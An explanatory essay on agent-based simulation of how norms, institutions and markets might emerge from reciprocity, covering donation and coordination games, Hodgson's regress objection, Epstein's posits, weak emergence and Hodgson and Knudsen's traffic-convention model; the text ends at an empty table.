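# Simulating How Norms, Institutions and Markets Emerge from Reciprocity Between Agents

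## Background: agents, games and social patterns

Agent-based simulation is a way to study societies by building small artificial ones on a computer. Researchers use it to find out how unplanned patterns, such as a custom or a going price, can emerge from many people dealing with one another. Much of economics and sociology takes norms, institutions and markets as given. Some researchers want to see whether these can emerge among agents who only return favours, remember their partners and adjust to them.

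In a hypothetical village, one household lends a neighbour its ladder because the neighbour lent it a saw in the spring. Some years later, everybody expects a household with a ladder to lend it, and people grumble about the one that won't. Then somebody posts a rule that tools must be returned within three days, and that anyone who keeps one longer owes the lender a day's work. Finally, one household buys six ladders and rents them out. Which of these steps must a modeller build into a simulation, and which can the simulation produce?

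Whether a simulation explains a pattern depends on what the modeller wrote into the program. If the modeller writes a line that makes households grumble at anyone who refuses a loan, the grumbling is a posit, an element the modeller supplies, and no run of the program can explain it. But if the program holds only households, tools, memories and a rule for returning favours, and after a while nearly every request for a ladder succeeds, the model has generated that success rate, because the modeller did not write it in. Some posits are easy to overlook. A household can lend a ladder only if it owns the ladder and gets it back, so even the simplest version of this village assumes some rules about property. For the rental business, the modeller must also supply a means of payment.

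In *Reciprocity as the Foundational Substrate of Society*, the computer scientist Egil Diau (2025) proposes that favours between individuals come first, that expectations shared across the population grow out of them, and that fixed rules come last. The village's history roughly follows this order. Diau offers a design and leaves most of the simulating for later. In that design, expectations arise from what the agents remember and how they adjust, while the designer imposes institutions as fixed constraints that every agent must obey and no agent's behaviour can alter.

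### What the modeller writes down

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many agents follow their own rules and interact, with no central controller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) dates the method to the 1970s and 1980s, when social scientists built models of segregation and cooperation. In *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer trace the idea of simulating individual households and firms to the late 1950s.

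Everything the modeller puts in goes by the name of microspecification, a term from Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*. For the tool-lending village it might look like this:

- There are 31 households, each with one tool and a record of who has lent to it.
- A household lends to anyone who lent to it last time, and to anyone it has never dealt with. Once a year it looks at another household and copies that household's habits if they have paid better.
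- At the start all the records are empty, and a few households never lend.
- A loan costs the lender something and is worth rather more to the borrower.
- Every day each household asks one other household, which the program picks at random, for a tool.

Nothing on the list sets the long-run level of lending. The modeller measures it at the end, perhaps as the share of requests that succeed in year fifty. Such a figure is a macrostate, meaning that it describes the whole population and that many different arrangements of households could produce it. Epstein also allows population-level patterns to influence agents, so a norm that has formed in the simulation may shape the agents who arrive later. He rules out an authority that is built into the program from the beginning.

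Published models have the same parts with more exact rules. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulates populations of up to 100,000 agents who play helping games over and over. An agent is little more than a list of probabilities, one for each way the last round or two could have gone, and each number gives the chance that the agent helps next time. After playing, an agent usually picks another at random and copies its strategy with probability

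1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_R − π_F)/2)),

where π_R is the other agent's payoff, π_F is its own, and β sets how much payoffs count. If the two did equally well, the chance of copying is one half. If the other earned one unit more, the chance is about 62 per cent at β = 1 and over 99 per cent at β = 10. Now and then an agent tries a random strategy instead. The habit of copying success is a posit here, and so are the payoffs. The amount of cooperation in the population is what Nowak reads off.

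Axtell and Farmer describe each run of such a model as a small theorem: if the agents start in these states and behave in these ways, they will be in those states after so many interactions. The result is exact, but it covers only those starting states and rules. The random choices are generated from a starting number, the seed, so rerunning the model with the same seed gives the same history. Modellers therefore run the program many times with different seeds and look at the spread of outcomes, since a single run in which a village ends up lending freely could be a fluke.

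*The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) provides a standard form for describing a model in seven parts, with enough detail for someone else to rebuild the program. One entry on the form covers the village question in general terms. *ODD Guidance and Checklists* (2020), the paper's supplement, asks modellers to state which results emerge from the agents' behaviour and which the rules impose. Imposed results are fairly predictable and hardly depend on what the agents do, while emergent results change, sometimes in unforeseen ways, when the agents or their surroundings change. The supplement treats this difference as one of degree. It also warns that the order in which agents act can have a very strong effect on the results, so that order is one of the model's assumptions too.

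### The donation game

Many of these models contain a game in the technical sense, a situation in which each player's outcome depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. In the donation game, one player can help another by giving them a benefit b at a cost c to themselves, where b is larger than c. For example, lending a ladder might cost the owner 1 (some wear and a day without it) and be worth 3 to the neighbour who borrows it.

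In the one-sided version, only the owner has a choice. If the owner helps, the owner gets −1 and the neighbour gets 3. Otherwise, both get 0. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes this version as the canonical benchmark for research on reputation and social norms. If each household has a tool the other needs and both decide at the same time, the payoffs are as follows, with the row household's number first.

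| | Neighbour lends | Neighbour refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Household lends** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Household refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Two households that lend to each other get 2 each, while two that refuse each other get 0. But if the neighbour lends, a household earns 3 by refusing and only 2 by lending. If the neighbour refuses, it earns 0 by refusing and −1 by lending. Whatever the neighbour does, refusing is better by 1, the cost of the loan. This makes the donation game a simple case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known model of a situation where each player does better by not cooperating, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

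A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual lending is not an equilibrium, because either household could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by refusing. If only one household lends, it could raise its payoff from −1 to 0 by refusing too, so mutual refusal is the only equilibrium.

A larger village does not change the result. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) gives the average payoffs in a population of N players where anyone may meet anyone, and refusers come out ahead of lenders by c + b/(N − 1) however many lenders there are. For 31 households that is 1 + 3/30, or 1.1. With 20 lenders in the village, a lender averages 0.9 and a refuser 2.0. With only 5, the figures are −0.6 and 0.5. (The extra tenth arises because lenders cannot borrow from themselves, so each of them has one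 lender fewer to meet.)

Allowing partial help doesn't change the donor's incentive either. In the graded game in *Second-order effects of mutation in continuous indirect reciprocity* (2023), the donor chooses a degree of help between 0 and 1, and the cost and benefit are proportional to it. Half a loan costs the donor 0.5 and brings the neighbour 1.5, so the donor still does better within that one encounter by giving less.

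So far, the households have had no past or future dealings with each other. If they meet repeatedly, or hear about each other from third parties, returning favours can sustain lending under certain conditions. The modeller then has to account for the memory or gossip involved, since neither follows from the payoffs in the table. The model may assume them from the start or generate them during the simulation.

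### The coordination game

Now suppose two villagers with carts meet in a narrow lane. They can pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they are stuck.

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both drivers keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, since a driver who alone switches to the right lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Both keeping right is an equilibrium for the same reason. The payoffs give no basis for choosing between the two, because swapping "left" and "right" throughout the table leaves it unchanged.

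There is also a third equilibrium, in which each driver tosses a fair coin and they pass half the time, but it is fragile. Suppose there are many drivers and a share p of them keep left. A driver who meets another at random earns p on average by keeping left and 1 − p by keeping right. If p rises above one half, left is the better choice, so drivers who notice this switch to it and p rises further. Below one half, drivers switch to the right instead and p keeps falling.

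So something other than the payoffs must determine which side people drive on. Drivers keep right in 165 countries and territories and left in 75. The economist H. Peyton Young thinks precedent often determines the choice. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) models this as a random process in which early accidents accumulate until everyone expects the same thing, and it uses the European rules of the road as one example. In a simulation, drivers might keep to the side they have seen others use most often. If the starting conditions favour neither side, about half of the runs that settle will settle on the left. Such a model produces a common side, but which side it is depends on chance.

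In Sweden, by contrast, parliament chose the side of the road. In a 1955 referendum, 83 per cent voted to keep driving on the left, but parliament approved a change to the right in 1963, and the whole country switched on 3 September 1967. A model that included a parliament could reproduce this fairly easily, but it would have to assume an institution to produce a rule of the road.

A solution of this kind is a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate, which people follow because others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) traces the idea to David Hume, who gave the example of two men rowing a boat in time without any agreement. It traces the game-theoretic form of the idea to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969.

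In the donation game, the outcome both households would prefer is not an equilibrium, so lending cannot last until something changes the situation. In the lane game, both good outcomes are already equilibria, and the modeller has to explain how the drivers reach one. The need to explain this process is much of Epstein's case for simulation. He argues that proving a pattern is a Nash equilibrium may explain why it persists, but not how people reached it.

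### Norm, institution, market

A norm is a shared way of behaving that people maintain by reacting to those who follow it and those who break it. An institution is a lasting system of social rules, often with roles and some means of enforcement. A market is an arrangement in which buyers and sellers exchange goods at prices. The grumbling at households that refuse to lend is a sign of a norm. The notice on the hall door, with somebody to settle quarrels about it, comes close to an institution. Ladder rental becomes a market once several households compete for customers.

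Scholars disagree about how to define all these terms, and whether a model succeeds can depend on which definition a reader accepts. In an entry for the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, Young defines social norms as customary rules that coordinate people's dealings with one another, and he includes the rule about which side of the road to drive on. By that definition, a simulation of the lane has produced a norm once the drivers settle on one side. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert would require more even for a convention, because she thinks a group must accept it as something its members ought to do. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that a convention doesn't need a group at all. In one of its examples, a woman takes a pill during the night and tips the bottle over so that in the morning she will know she has taken it. On this view she has a convention with herself, because she could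 just as well have tipped the bottle over to mean the opposite.

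## The case against taking institutions as given, and whether a model can start without any

Diau's plan to begin with favours between individuals comes with a complaint about older social theory. Sociologists and economists often explain what people do by pointing to norms, markets or property, and Diau thinks they rarely explain where these came from. The argument has four steps:

1. Theories in sociology and economics use norms, markets and property to explain how people behave.
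2. These theories do not show how people's behaviour produced the norms, markets and property.
3. A theory does not explain what it assumes.
4. So somebody still has to explain norms, markets and property, starting from individuals and their dealings.

If someone asks an economist why the household that rents out ladders charges two coins a day, the economist might answer that a rival charges two and customers would leave if the price went up. That explains the price, provided that ladders belong to somebody, people accept coins and renters bring the ladders back, but it doesn't explain any of those conditions.

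Diau mainly criticizes four people. The sociologists Émile Durkheim and Talcott Parsons supposedly assumed that institutions come before individual action, and the economists Ronald Coase and Douglass North supposedly treated governance as coming from outside the economy. Diau objects similarly to much work on groups of AI agents, because its designers tend to give the agents shared goals or norms at the start. In all these cases, Diau wants a description of how norms and institutions emerge that is exact enough to simulate.

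Few would dispute that assuming institutions exist does not explain how they arose. Whether earlier theorists left out the origins of institutions is a historical question, and the criticism fits some of them much better than others.

### How fair the complaint is

The criticism fits Durkheim well. He defined a social fact as a way of acting that constrains individuals from outside and exists independently of what any one of them does. He thought the causes of social life lay in how individuals form groups, but the economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2007) points out in *Institutions and Individuals* that Durkheim never explained how grouping has this effect and fell back on metaphors such as "social currents". Durkheim also ruled out the kind of explanation Diau seeks. He told sociologists they could be sure that any explanation of a social phenomenon directly by a psychological one was false. Parsons,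 partly under Durkheim's influence, also left psychology aside and stressed the power of norms.

But Durkheim had a reason for putting society first. He wrote in 1893 that "in a contract not everything is contractual", a remark that Hodgson (2006) takes up in *What Are Institutions?*. Two villagers may agree that one will return the other's ladder on Friday without discussing whether a broken rung matters or why the agreement binds them. They rely on a shared understanding that existed before they met. If every exchange depends on rules that the parties did not make, social rules can hardly have begun with exchange.

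Coase is a less suitable target. Diau cites *The Problem of Social Cost*, in which Coase takes a system of legal rights and asks what difference it makes who holds them. He asks, for example, what changes when the law makes a rancher pay for a neighbour's corn that his cattle trampled. Coase assumes property law here, but he was not trying to explain it. In an earlier paper he did explain an institution, the firm, by starting from another, the market. He asked why firms exist when people could buy everything they need from one another, and answered that using the market has costs.

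The complaint applies least to North, whose book cited by Diau has "institutional change" in its title. North compares institutions to the rules of a game and organisations, such as firms and trade unions, to the teams. He treats how teams play and how rules arise and change as separate things to model, and he later wrote that institutions evolve through their interaction with organisations. In a 2002 letter that Hodgson prints, North calls the entrepreneurs of organisations the key players in institutional change. In the village, a club of ladder renters might press for a stricter rule on late returns, and the new rule would affect how well the club does.

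Diau also lists Elinor Ostrom among those who take institutions as given. But Ostrom's book, subtitled *The Evolution of Institutions for Collective Action*, describes how some people who shared a pasture, a fishery or an underground water supply made rules for its use and enforced those rules themselves. Water users near Los Angeles, for example, negotiated limits on pumping with help from the courts.

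Coase, North and Ostrom are associated with the new institutional economics. *The Approach of Institutional Economics* (Hodgson, 1998) describes this school as trying to explain institutions from a fixed model of individual behaviour, starting from an imaginary "state of nature" without institutions. That is very close to the account Diau finds missing. Carl Menger had tried something like it for money in the nineteenth century, and in 1981 Andrew Schotter used game theory to try it for institutions in general. In a later article, Hodgson credits the school with putting institutions back on the agenda of economics and notes that its members had won four Nobel prizes since 1991. In 2004 Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen published a formal model of a traffic convention, and in 2008 they published one of how the enforcement of property rights emerges in early trade.

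People have long tried to derive institutions, so the complaint that theorists take them as given applies more narrowly. Durkheim and Parsons mostly did not try to derive them. Standard price theory begins with owners and markets, and Hodgson notes that Kenneth Arrow, one of its leading figures, acknowledged in 1994 that it needs social elements even under its strictest assumptions. North and Ostrom described how rules change, but largely in prose, which can skip a step without anyone noticing. A program with a missing step either fails to run or does something its author did not expect. This is a good reason to want simulations, but it doesn't show that the prose accounts are wrong.

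A theorist who assumes an institution doesn't always have to explain it. An engineer studying why carts collide at one bend in a lane can assume that drivers keep left. The obligation falls on people who claim to explain the institution itself, and Coase didn't claim to explain property law. Diau does claim to explain institutions, and promises to start from agents who have no shared norms, authority or symbolic agreement, though Hodgson doubts that anyone can start there.

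### The regress objection

Hodgson credits the core of his argument to another economist, Alexander Field. Field (1979) complained in *On the Explanation of Rules Using Rational Choice Models* that economists had not faced the problems of method in explaining rules. According to Hodgson, Field showed that economists who try to explain the origin of institutions always start with people who already follow some rules.

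Game theory provides the clearest case of a model that has to start with some rules. Suppose a theorist explains why villagers keep left on a lane by modelling their choice as a game in which keeping left is an equilibrium. The rules of this game are that each driver has two options, both choose at once, and neither can demand a toll. To explain why neither can demand a toll, the theorist might add an earlier game in which the villagers bargain over who may use the lane. But that game needs rules about who takes part and what counts as a settlement. The theorist might explain those with another game, which would need rules too. However many games the theorist adds, the earliest one will have rules that the theorist hasn't explained with a game.

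How much this proves depends on what the leftover rules are. Some features of the lane game are physical, since the lane is narrow and two carts cannot be in the same place. If a theorist could get back to a game with only physical rules, the regress would stop at something that is not an institution. That is hard, because somebody strong enough could block the lane and demand a toll. To rule this out, the theorist has to assume either a custom against tolls or a village in which nobody is that strong.

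Hodgson finds the same difficulty in the work of Oliver Williamson, who wanted to explain why firms exist. Williamson wrote in 1975 that "in the beginning there were markets", and that people set up firms where this was cheaper than dealing through the market. Hodgson objects that a market is itself an institution, with customs of exchange, ways of spreading information and, above all, private property. In 1983 Williamson argued that property could itself arise from dealings between individuals, without a state. Hodgson replies that these individuals would still need a language and some shared notion of ownership.

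Hodgson writes that all institutions depend on other institutions, with the possible exception of language. He takes the point from the philosopher John Searle, who calls language the basic social institution because all the others presuppose it and it does not presuppose them. Hodgson thinks that institutions always require at least a few common rules of interpretation. A villager can hold on to a ladder without words, but for it to be hers while she is away from it, her neighbours need some shared idea of what makes it hers.

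Hodgson extends the argument to individual choice. People need concepts to interpret what they see, and they learn many of these concepts from others. The economist Young-Back Choi built a theory of conventions on individuals who adopt a "paradigm" for interpreting an uncertain world. Hodgson asks how they choose one, since the choice already requires some way of interpreting the world. He makes a similar point about the rational agents of economic theory. Any procedure for finding the best option consists of rules, so such procedures cannot explain where all rules come from.

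This applies to simulations. For example, Nowak's copying formula requires agents to observe each other's payoffs on a common scale, and running the model cannot show how that scale arose.

Many institutions also need other institutions to enforce them. Language and the rule of the road need little outside enforcement, because speakers want to be understood and drivers want to avoid collisions. But a thief gains by violating property rights, and Hodgson cites Itai Sened's 1997 argument that these rights need an outside institution, such as a state, to enforce them. Traders have sometimes formed coalitions to protect one another's goods, but Hodgson thinks such coalitions take on the qualities of a state when they do this. He leaves open whether some other strong institution could enforce property rights.

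Hodgson does not conclude from this that institutions explain everything. A villager's aims depend partly on the customs she grew up with, those customs depend partly on what earlier villagers wanted, and so on back. He compares this to the chicken and the egg, and thinks it is arbitrary to treat either individuals or institutions as the foundation. Individuals and institutions are not quite alike, since everybody is born into institutions that already exist. But he thinks it is more sensible to study how both develop, with new institutions growing partly out of old ones, than to ask which came first. *The Evolution of Institutions* (Hodgson, 2002) set out an agenda for this research. Masahiko Aoki, a prominent member of the new school, had by then accepted much of the criticism. In 2001 he wrote that analysis must always start from individuals and some institutions, however primitive.

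### Where the regress could stop

Taken literally, an infinite regress of institutions is impossible, because social rules as Hodgson defines them depend on some use of language, and our ancestors once had no language. Diau cites the primatologist Frans de Waal, who found that chimpanzees exchange grooming for food. They do this without anything Hodgson would call an institution. Hodgson also grants, in a footnote about newborn infants, that much of our initial capacity to learn must be instinctive. The chain of institutions therefore probably ends in instincts and abilities that are not institutions. Returning favours could be one of these, which helps Diau's case.

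Diau's human examples don't help in the same way. One is the kula ring of the Trobriand Islands, in which partners pass prestige goods over long distances and expect a return later. The ring shows that a large system of exchange can work without courts or written contracts. But its members have a language, reputations and firm expectations about what a partner owes, so they aren't living without institutions in Hodgson's sense, which is broad enough to include table manners.

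Much of the disagreement comes from the word "institution". For Diau, an institution appears when people turn shared expectations into codified roles, rules or records. A modeller can certainly start without institutions in this narrow sense. For Hodgson, any established system of social rules is an institution, including language, so no simulation of people who ask for, lend and return things can start without one. A modeller who claims to start without institutions may have left out courts but still assumed language, so the claim is of little use until the modeller says which institutions are missing.

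In *Economics, Biology, and Culture*, a review of one of Hodgson's books, Field (2003) later warned against the opposite mistake of treating culture and institutions as "superorganic", meaning that they have powers beyond those of the people involved. He agreed that nobody can understand a society by studying a single person, but he argued that culture and institutions consist of the combined characteristics of individuals, such as their beliefs about how the world works, who is a friend and who deserves deference. He also thought that evolution has left people everywhere with certain inclinations, which limit how far societies can differ. He urged Hodgson's side to accept methodological individualism, the principle that social phenomena should be explained through individuals.

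Hodgson answers that the principle has two versions. The first explains society by individuals alone, which he says nobody has ever managed to do. The second explains it by individuals and the relations between them, and he accepts this version but sees no reason to call it individualism. Field seems close to this position, since his own list includes beliefs about who deserves deference, and those are beliefs about a relation. Agent-based models fit the version Hodgson accepts, because the modeller specifies relations as well as agents.

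### Positing and generating

Epstein, one of the founders of the method, argues in *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) that every model must posit some elements, which may even be whole institutions. He rejects some readers' interpretation of his longstanding motto, "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it", as a demand that a model generate everything in it. He sees nothing wrong with a modeller including the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, as a single agent and leaving it unexplained. If every element had to be generated, whatever generated it would need generating too, and it would be "turtles all the way down". He adds that biological evolution also began with things it did not produce, the chemical elements and the laws of physics.

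Epstein and Hodgson agree that every theory must take some elements as given. Hodgson objects to the claim that these starting elements include no institutions. Epstein does not make this claim, so the objection does not apply to his position. Theorists who say they have derived institutions from individuals alone do make it, and Epstein's reply does not defend them. He argues only that they were free to posit an institution, and if they did, they have not derived institutions from individuals alone.

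Diau says that institutions emerge from reciprocity but has the modeller write them in as fixed rules. By Diau's own principle, a simulation built this way would not explain the institutions, though it might still explain how agents behave once the rules are in place.

A claim that a model derives a norm is hard to assess unless it lists what the model assumes. If the claim is that a model derives a norm of lending from ownership, memory and imitation, other researchers can check it and then try to derive the same norm from fewer assumptions. A second model that produces the norm from memory and imitation, without assuming ownership, explains more than the first.

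Often, however, neither model's list of assumptions contains the other's. One model might assume ownership and generate lending, while another assumes lending and generates ownership. Joining their results would be circular, because each institution would explain the other and nothing would explain the pair. Joining models is risky even without a circle. Suppose one model derives ownership from the ability to hold and defend things, and another derives lending from ownership and memory. Holding, defending and memory may still not be enough for lending, because lending puts things in other people's hands and could undermine the ownership it depends on. Somebody has to run the combined model to find out.

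A simulation can handle the chicken-and-egg problem because it runs through time. Ownership this year affects lending this year, which affects ownership next year. This process is not circular, and it is the kind Hodgson wants to study. But the modeller has to supply a state for year one, and the regress stops at that state and the rules for updating it.

It also matters how much each assumption contributes to the result. Hodgson discusses a 1962 example in which the economist Gary Becker showed that demand can fall as prices rise even if people are not rational. Suppose each household in the village has 12 coins a month to divide between renting a ladder and buying eggs, and picks the split at random. On average it spends 6 coins on the ladder, which pays for 3 days at 2 coins a day, or 1.5 days at 4 coins a day. Average demand halves when the price doubles, even though no household compares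 prices.

The households behave at random, and the demand curve comes from the modeller's requirement that they pay for what they take and spend no more than they have. A modeller could report that the curve emerged from individual behaviour, but this would be true only in a sense.

### The village's list of posits

Steven Lukes said that in the philosopher Karl Popper's attempt to explain society through individuals, the social phenomena had only been "swept under the carpet". The specification for the tool-lending village has a similar problem. The program ensures that every request is understood, that "lent" and "refused" mean the same to everyone, and that a borrowed tool always goes back to its owner, but the specification mentions none of this.

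The table lists what the modeller must assume at each stage of the village's history. Each row also requires everything assumed in the rows above it, except what the modeller has found a way to generate.

| Stage | What the modeller supplies | What a run could generate |
|---|---|---|
| Households lend tools | Ownership and return of tools, memory of past loans, shared meanings, the habit of returning favours, a rule for copying | The share of requests that succeed |
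| People grumble at those who refuse | Some way to learn of refusals, and grumbling as a possible reaction | How many people grumble, and at whom |
| A notice sets a three-day limit and a penalty | Writing, a way to count days, somebody entitled to post rules | How many people obey, or which limit they choose if the program offers several |
| A household rents out six ladders | A means of payment, a way to acquire more ladders | The price, and how many people rent |

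Some of these assumptions are easier to remove than others. The habit of returning favours is an assumption because the specification gives it to nearly every household. Nowak's model shows one way to remove it. Returning favours is just one of the strategies his agents might try, so if it spreads, the model has generated it from memory, payoffs and copying.

Shared meanings are harder to remove, but a modeller can get by with fewer of them. A household that goes only by its own past dealings needs to recognise its neighbours and tell a loan from a refusal, but it doesn't need to talk about them. Once households act on gossip, they need a common way to report what somebody did. They also have to agree on what counts as a refusal, for example when the ladder requested is already out on loan. Hodgson's argument about language is therefore a stronger objection to models of reputation than to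 models in which agents remember only what happened to them.

Ownership is the easiest assumption to miss, because it is built into the payoffs. The donation game's cost of 1 for lending a ladder assumes that the ladder comes back, and so that everyone in the village already respects property. Suppose the ladder is worth 20 to whoever has it, and one borrower in ten keeps it. The expected cost of lending is then 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 3, which is as much as a day's use is worth to the neighbour. If one borrower in five keeps the ladder, the expected cost is 5.

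To avoid assuming ownership, the modeller would have to let borrowers keep the ladder and see whether they return it anyway. They might if the others refuse to deal with anyone who keeps things. Each round of mutual lending is worth 2 to a household. A borrower who keeps the ladder gains 20 but loses all future rounds, so returning it is the better choice only if the borrower expects more than ten of them. That is quite likely in a village where people stay for life, and the return of ladders would then be a result of the model. But the calculation assumes that the whole village refuses to deal with the offender, including households that never lent him anything. Those households would have to hear about the ladder and agree that he should have returned it, so the modeller would have replaced the assumption of ownership with gossip and a shared idea of what a borrower owes.

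## What it means to call a social pattern an emergent macrostate

Posits describe what goes into a model, but to describe its output, a modeller has to combine many facts about separate agents into one fact about the population.

Suppose the state of each of the village's 31 households is 1 if it currently lends and 0 if it doesn't. The state of the whole village is then a list, x = (x₁, x₂, …, x₃₁). A macrostate is the value of a function that takes the whole list and returns a summary, such as the share of households that lend:

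M(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₃₁) / 31

There are about 2.1 billion possible lists and only 32 possible shares, so most shares correspond to many lists. For example, 84,672,315 different lists contain exactly 20 lenders. The share can change only if at least one household starts or stops lending, but it stays the same when one household stops and another starts.

Almost any summary fits this definition, including the number of lenders who live in even-numbered houses, but some summaries explain much more than others. The philosopher Mark Bedau (2002), in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, gives the example of a transit strike that puts so many cars on the road that everyone in an office is late. Each worker got stuck behind particular cars, and a complete history of those cars would explain the delays. But that history would leave out the fact that the workers would have been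 late behind any other cars too, because the strike had pushed traffic density above a critical level.

### Weak emergence

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Bedau calls a macrostate weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's rules, its starting state and any outside or random events along the way, but only by simulation. Simulating means applying the rules to the starting state to get the next state, applying them again to that state, and so on. A macrostate is not weakly emergent if a formula can give the answer for step 1,000 without working through the 999 steps before it.

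Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a step earlier, and a live cell survives if two or three were. It is easy to work out from these rules that a square block of four live cells will never change. But one pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows and scatters debris. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

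The coordination game in the narrow lane does have a short cut, since comparing the payoffs p and 1 − p is enough to show that the drivers will end up on one side. A simulation could generate this convention, but the convention would hardly be weakly emergent. (Whether a set of rules is enough to produce a pattern, which Joshua Epstein calls generative sufficiency, is a separate matter.)

Some philosophers doubt that weak emergence is a feature of the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* mentions Jessica Wilson's objection that it concerns only what we can know. Bedau replies that even a calculator with unlimited speed would have to go through every step. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, similarly defines emergence by whether a simulation is impossible to compress, which does not depend on anyone's cognitive abilities.

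This reply makes weak emergence objective but harder to establish, because a modeller who knows of no short cut has not shown that none exists. There is a proof that no short cut works for every pattern in the Game of Life, because these patterns can carry out any computation and no method can predict for every computation whether it will stop. A social simulation may have no such proof, and then calling its patterns "weakly emergent" is a reasonable guess.

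Some people use "emergence" for a much stronger claim, that a whole has causal powers that its parts and their interactions do not account for. Bedau calls this strong emergence and finds it "uncomfortably like magic". He notes that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, most of them about 25 years old, by two scientists. Joshua Epstein also rejects strong emergence, as an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between the large scale and the small.

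A simulation cannot provide evidence of strong emergence, because the program computes each new state from only the old state, the rules and perhaps some random numbers, so the whole has no additional effect of its own. If a modeller wants households to respond to the village's average level of lending, they have to write a rule that gives households the average as an input, so the model assumes that the average affects them.

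### Forty cars on a ring

The traffic simulation in Hodgson and Knudsen's *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention* (2004) shows how much a modeller has to write in to get even a simple convention. Twenty cars drive clockwise and 20 counter-clockwise around a two-lane ring divided into 100 zones. The cars take turns to move. On its turn, a car advances one zone, and its driver chooses only whether to be on the left or the right, relative to the direction of travel.

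To choose a side, the driver looks at the next ten zones and calculates

E = w_S·S·(2s − 1) + w_O·O·(2o − 1) + w_A·A·(r − l) + w_H·H·h

If E is above zero the driver goes left, and otherwise right. The four terms work as follows:

- **Traffic going the same way.** Here s is the share of these cars that are on the left. If they all are, 2s − 1 equals 1, and if they are evenly split it equals 0.
- **Oncoming traffic.** Here o is the share of oncoming cars that are on their own left. If most of them keep left, it is safer for the driver to keep left too.
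- **Immediate danger.** If there is a car in the very next zone on the right, r is 1, and if there is one on the left, l is 1. A car on the right alone pushes the driver left.
- **Habit.** Here h, the driver's habituation, runs from −1 for a firm habit of driving on the right to 1 for a firm habit of driving on the left.

The capital letters S, O, A and H stand for the driver's personal dispositions. The program draws them at random, with an average of 1, when it creates the driver, and they never change. The modellers set the weights w, which are the same for every driver. With a small probability ε, the driver mistakenly does the opposite of the formula's result.

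Habituation starts at zero. On each turn it rises by 1/(10 + n) if the driver is on the left and falls by the same amount if the driver is on the right, where n is the number of moves the driver has made. A driver who always keeps left reaches the maximum of 1 after 19 moves. Old habits are much harder to change. After 200 moves on the left, a driver would need about 360 moves on the right to bring habituation back to zero.

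Suppose a driver has average dispositions, the first three weights are 1.4, 0.9 and 0.7, and the habit weight is 1. Of the cars going the same way, 60 per cent are on the left, which adds 0.28 to E. Only a quarter of the oncoming cars are on their left, which subtracts 0.45. The next zone is empty, which adds nothing. Without habit, E is −0.17 and the driver goes right. But if the driver has already made four moves on the left, habituation is about 0.32, E is about 0.15, and the driver stays on the left.

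If a car moves into a place that another car occupies, both drivers die, whoever was at fault. The program replaces them with two new drivers, who have random dispositions and no habits. Drivers with unsuitable dispositions tend to die sooner, so over time more of the population has suitable ones.

### How often a convention forms

Hodgson and Knudsen measure the outcome with a number, C. They take the share of cars on the left after every move, average it over a run of 20,000 moves (500 for each car), and subtract the result from 1 if it is below one half. C is close to 1 if nearly all the cars keep to the same side for nearly the whole run, and 0.5 if the cars spend equal time on both sides.

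They tried five habit weights and five error rates, with 200 runs for each of the 25 combinations (5,000 in total). For the other three weights they used the values in the example above, which give the best convergence when drivers have no habits. The table shows the average C for some of the combinations.

| Error rate | No habit | Habit weight 0.5 | Habit weight 1 | Habit weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
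| 0 | 0.638 | 0.966 | 0.975 | 0.971 |
| 1 per cent | 0.592 | 0.843 | 0.946 | 0.962 |
| 2 per cent | 0.577 | 0.778 | 0.902 | 0.944 |

Without habit, the drivers mostly fail to establish a lasting convention, even though each of them tends to follow the traffic. One mistake can also kill two experienced drivers, and their replacements may cause more collisions, so a run of accidents can destroy a convention that has already formed.

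A low C can also result from a change of convention. With no habit and no errors, all 40 cars were on the same side 36 per cent of the time. If the majority had never changed sides during a run, C would have averaged at least 0.68, since the cars would have been unanimous 36 per cent of the time and at worst evenly split the rest. The actual average was 0.638, so the majority must have switched sides in some runs. C is itself a macrostate, and it takes similar values for a population that never agrees and one that agrees on the left and later on the right.

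In some runs no common side emerged because the drivers were too good at avoiding each other. Groups with opposite habits met, swerved around each other and carried on. In one such run, 18 of the 40 cars kept to the opposite side from the rest. That run had no errors, and no collisions after the first few moves. No drivers died, so no new ones arrived to upset the pattern, and it became permanent.

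To test whether habit matters as much under other conditions, Hodgson and Knudsen chose 30 random settings of the first three weights. They combined each with four habit weights and three error rates, and ran each of the 360 combinations 100 times. In a regression, the habit weight alone explained 62 per cent of the variation in convergence. Adding the error rate and the other three weights raised this to only 65 per cent.

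The 62 per cent depends on how much the modellers varied each factor, and they varied the error rate only between 0 and 2 per cent, so it is not a general measure of how important habit is. It also depends on how far drivers can see. Habit helps most when they can see ten zones. In longer runs at that distance, raising the habit weight from 0 to 1 increased the average C from 0.56 to 0.88. When drivers could see 30 zones, C was 0.98 with or without habit. Habit seems to make up for a lack of information about the road.

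The table below separates what Hodgson and Knudsen wrote in from what the program generated.

| | Written in | Generated |
|---|---|---|
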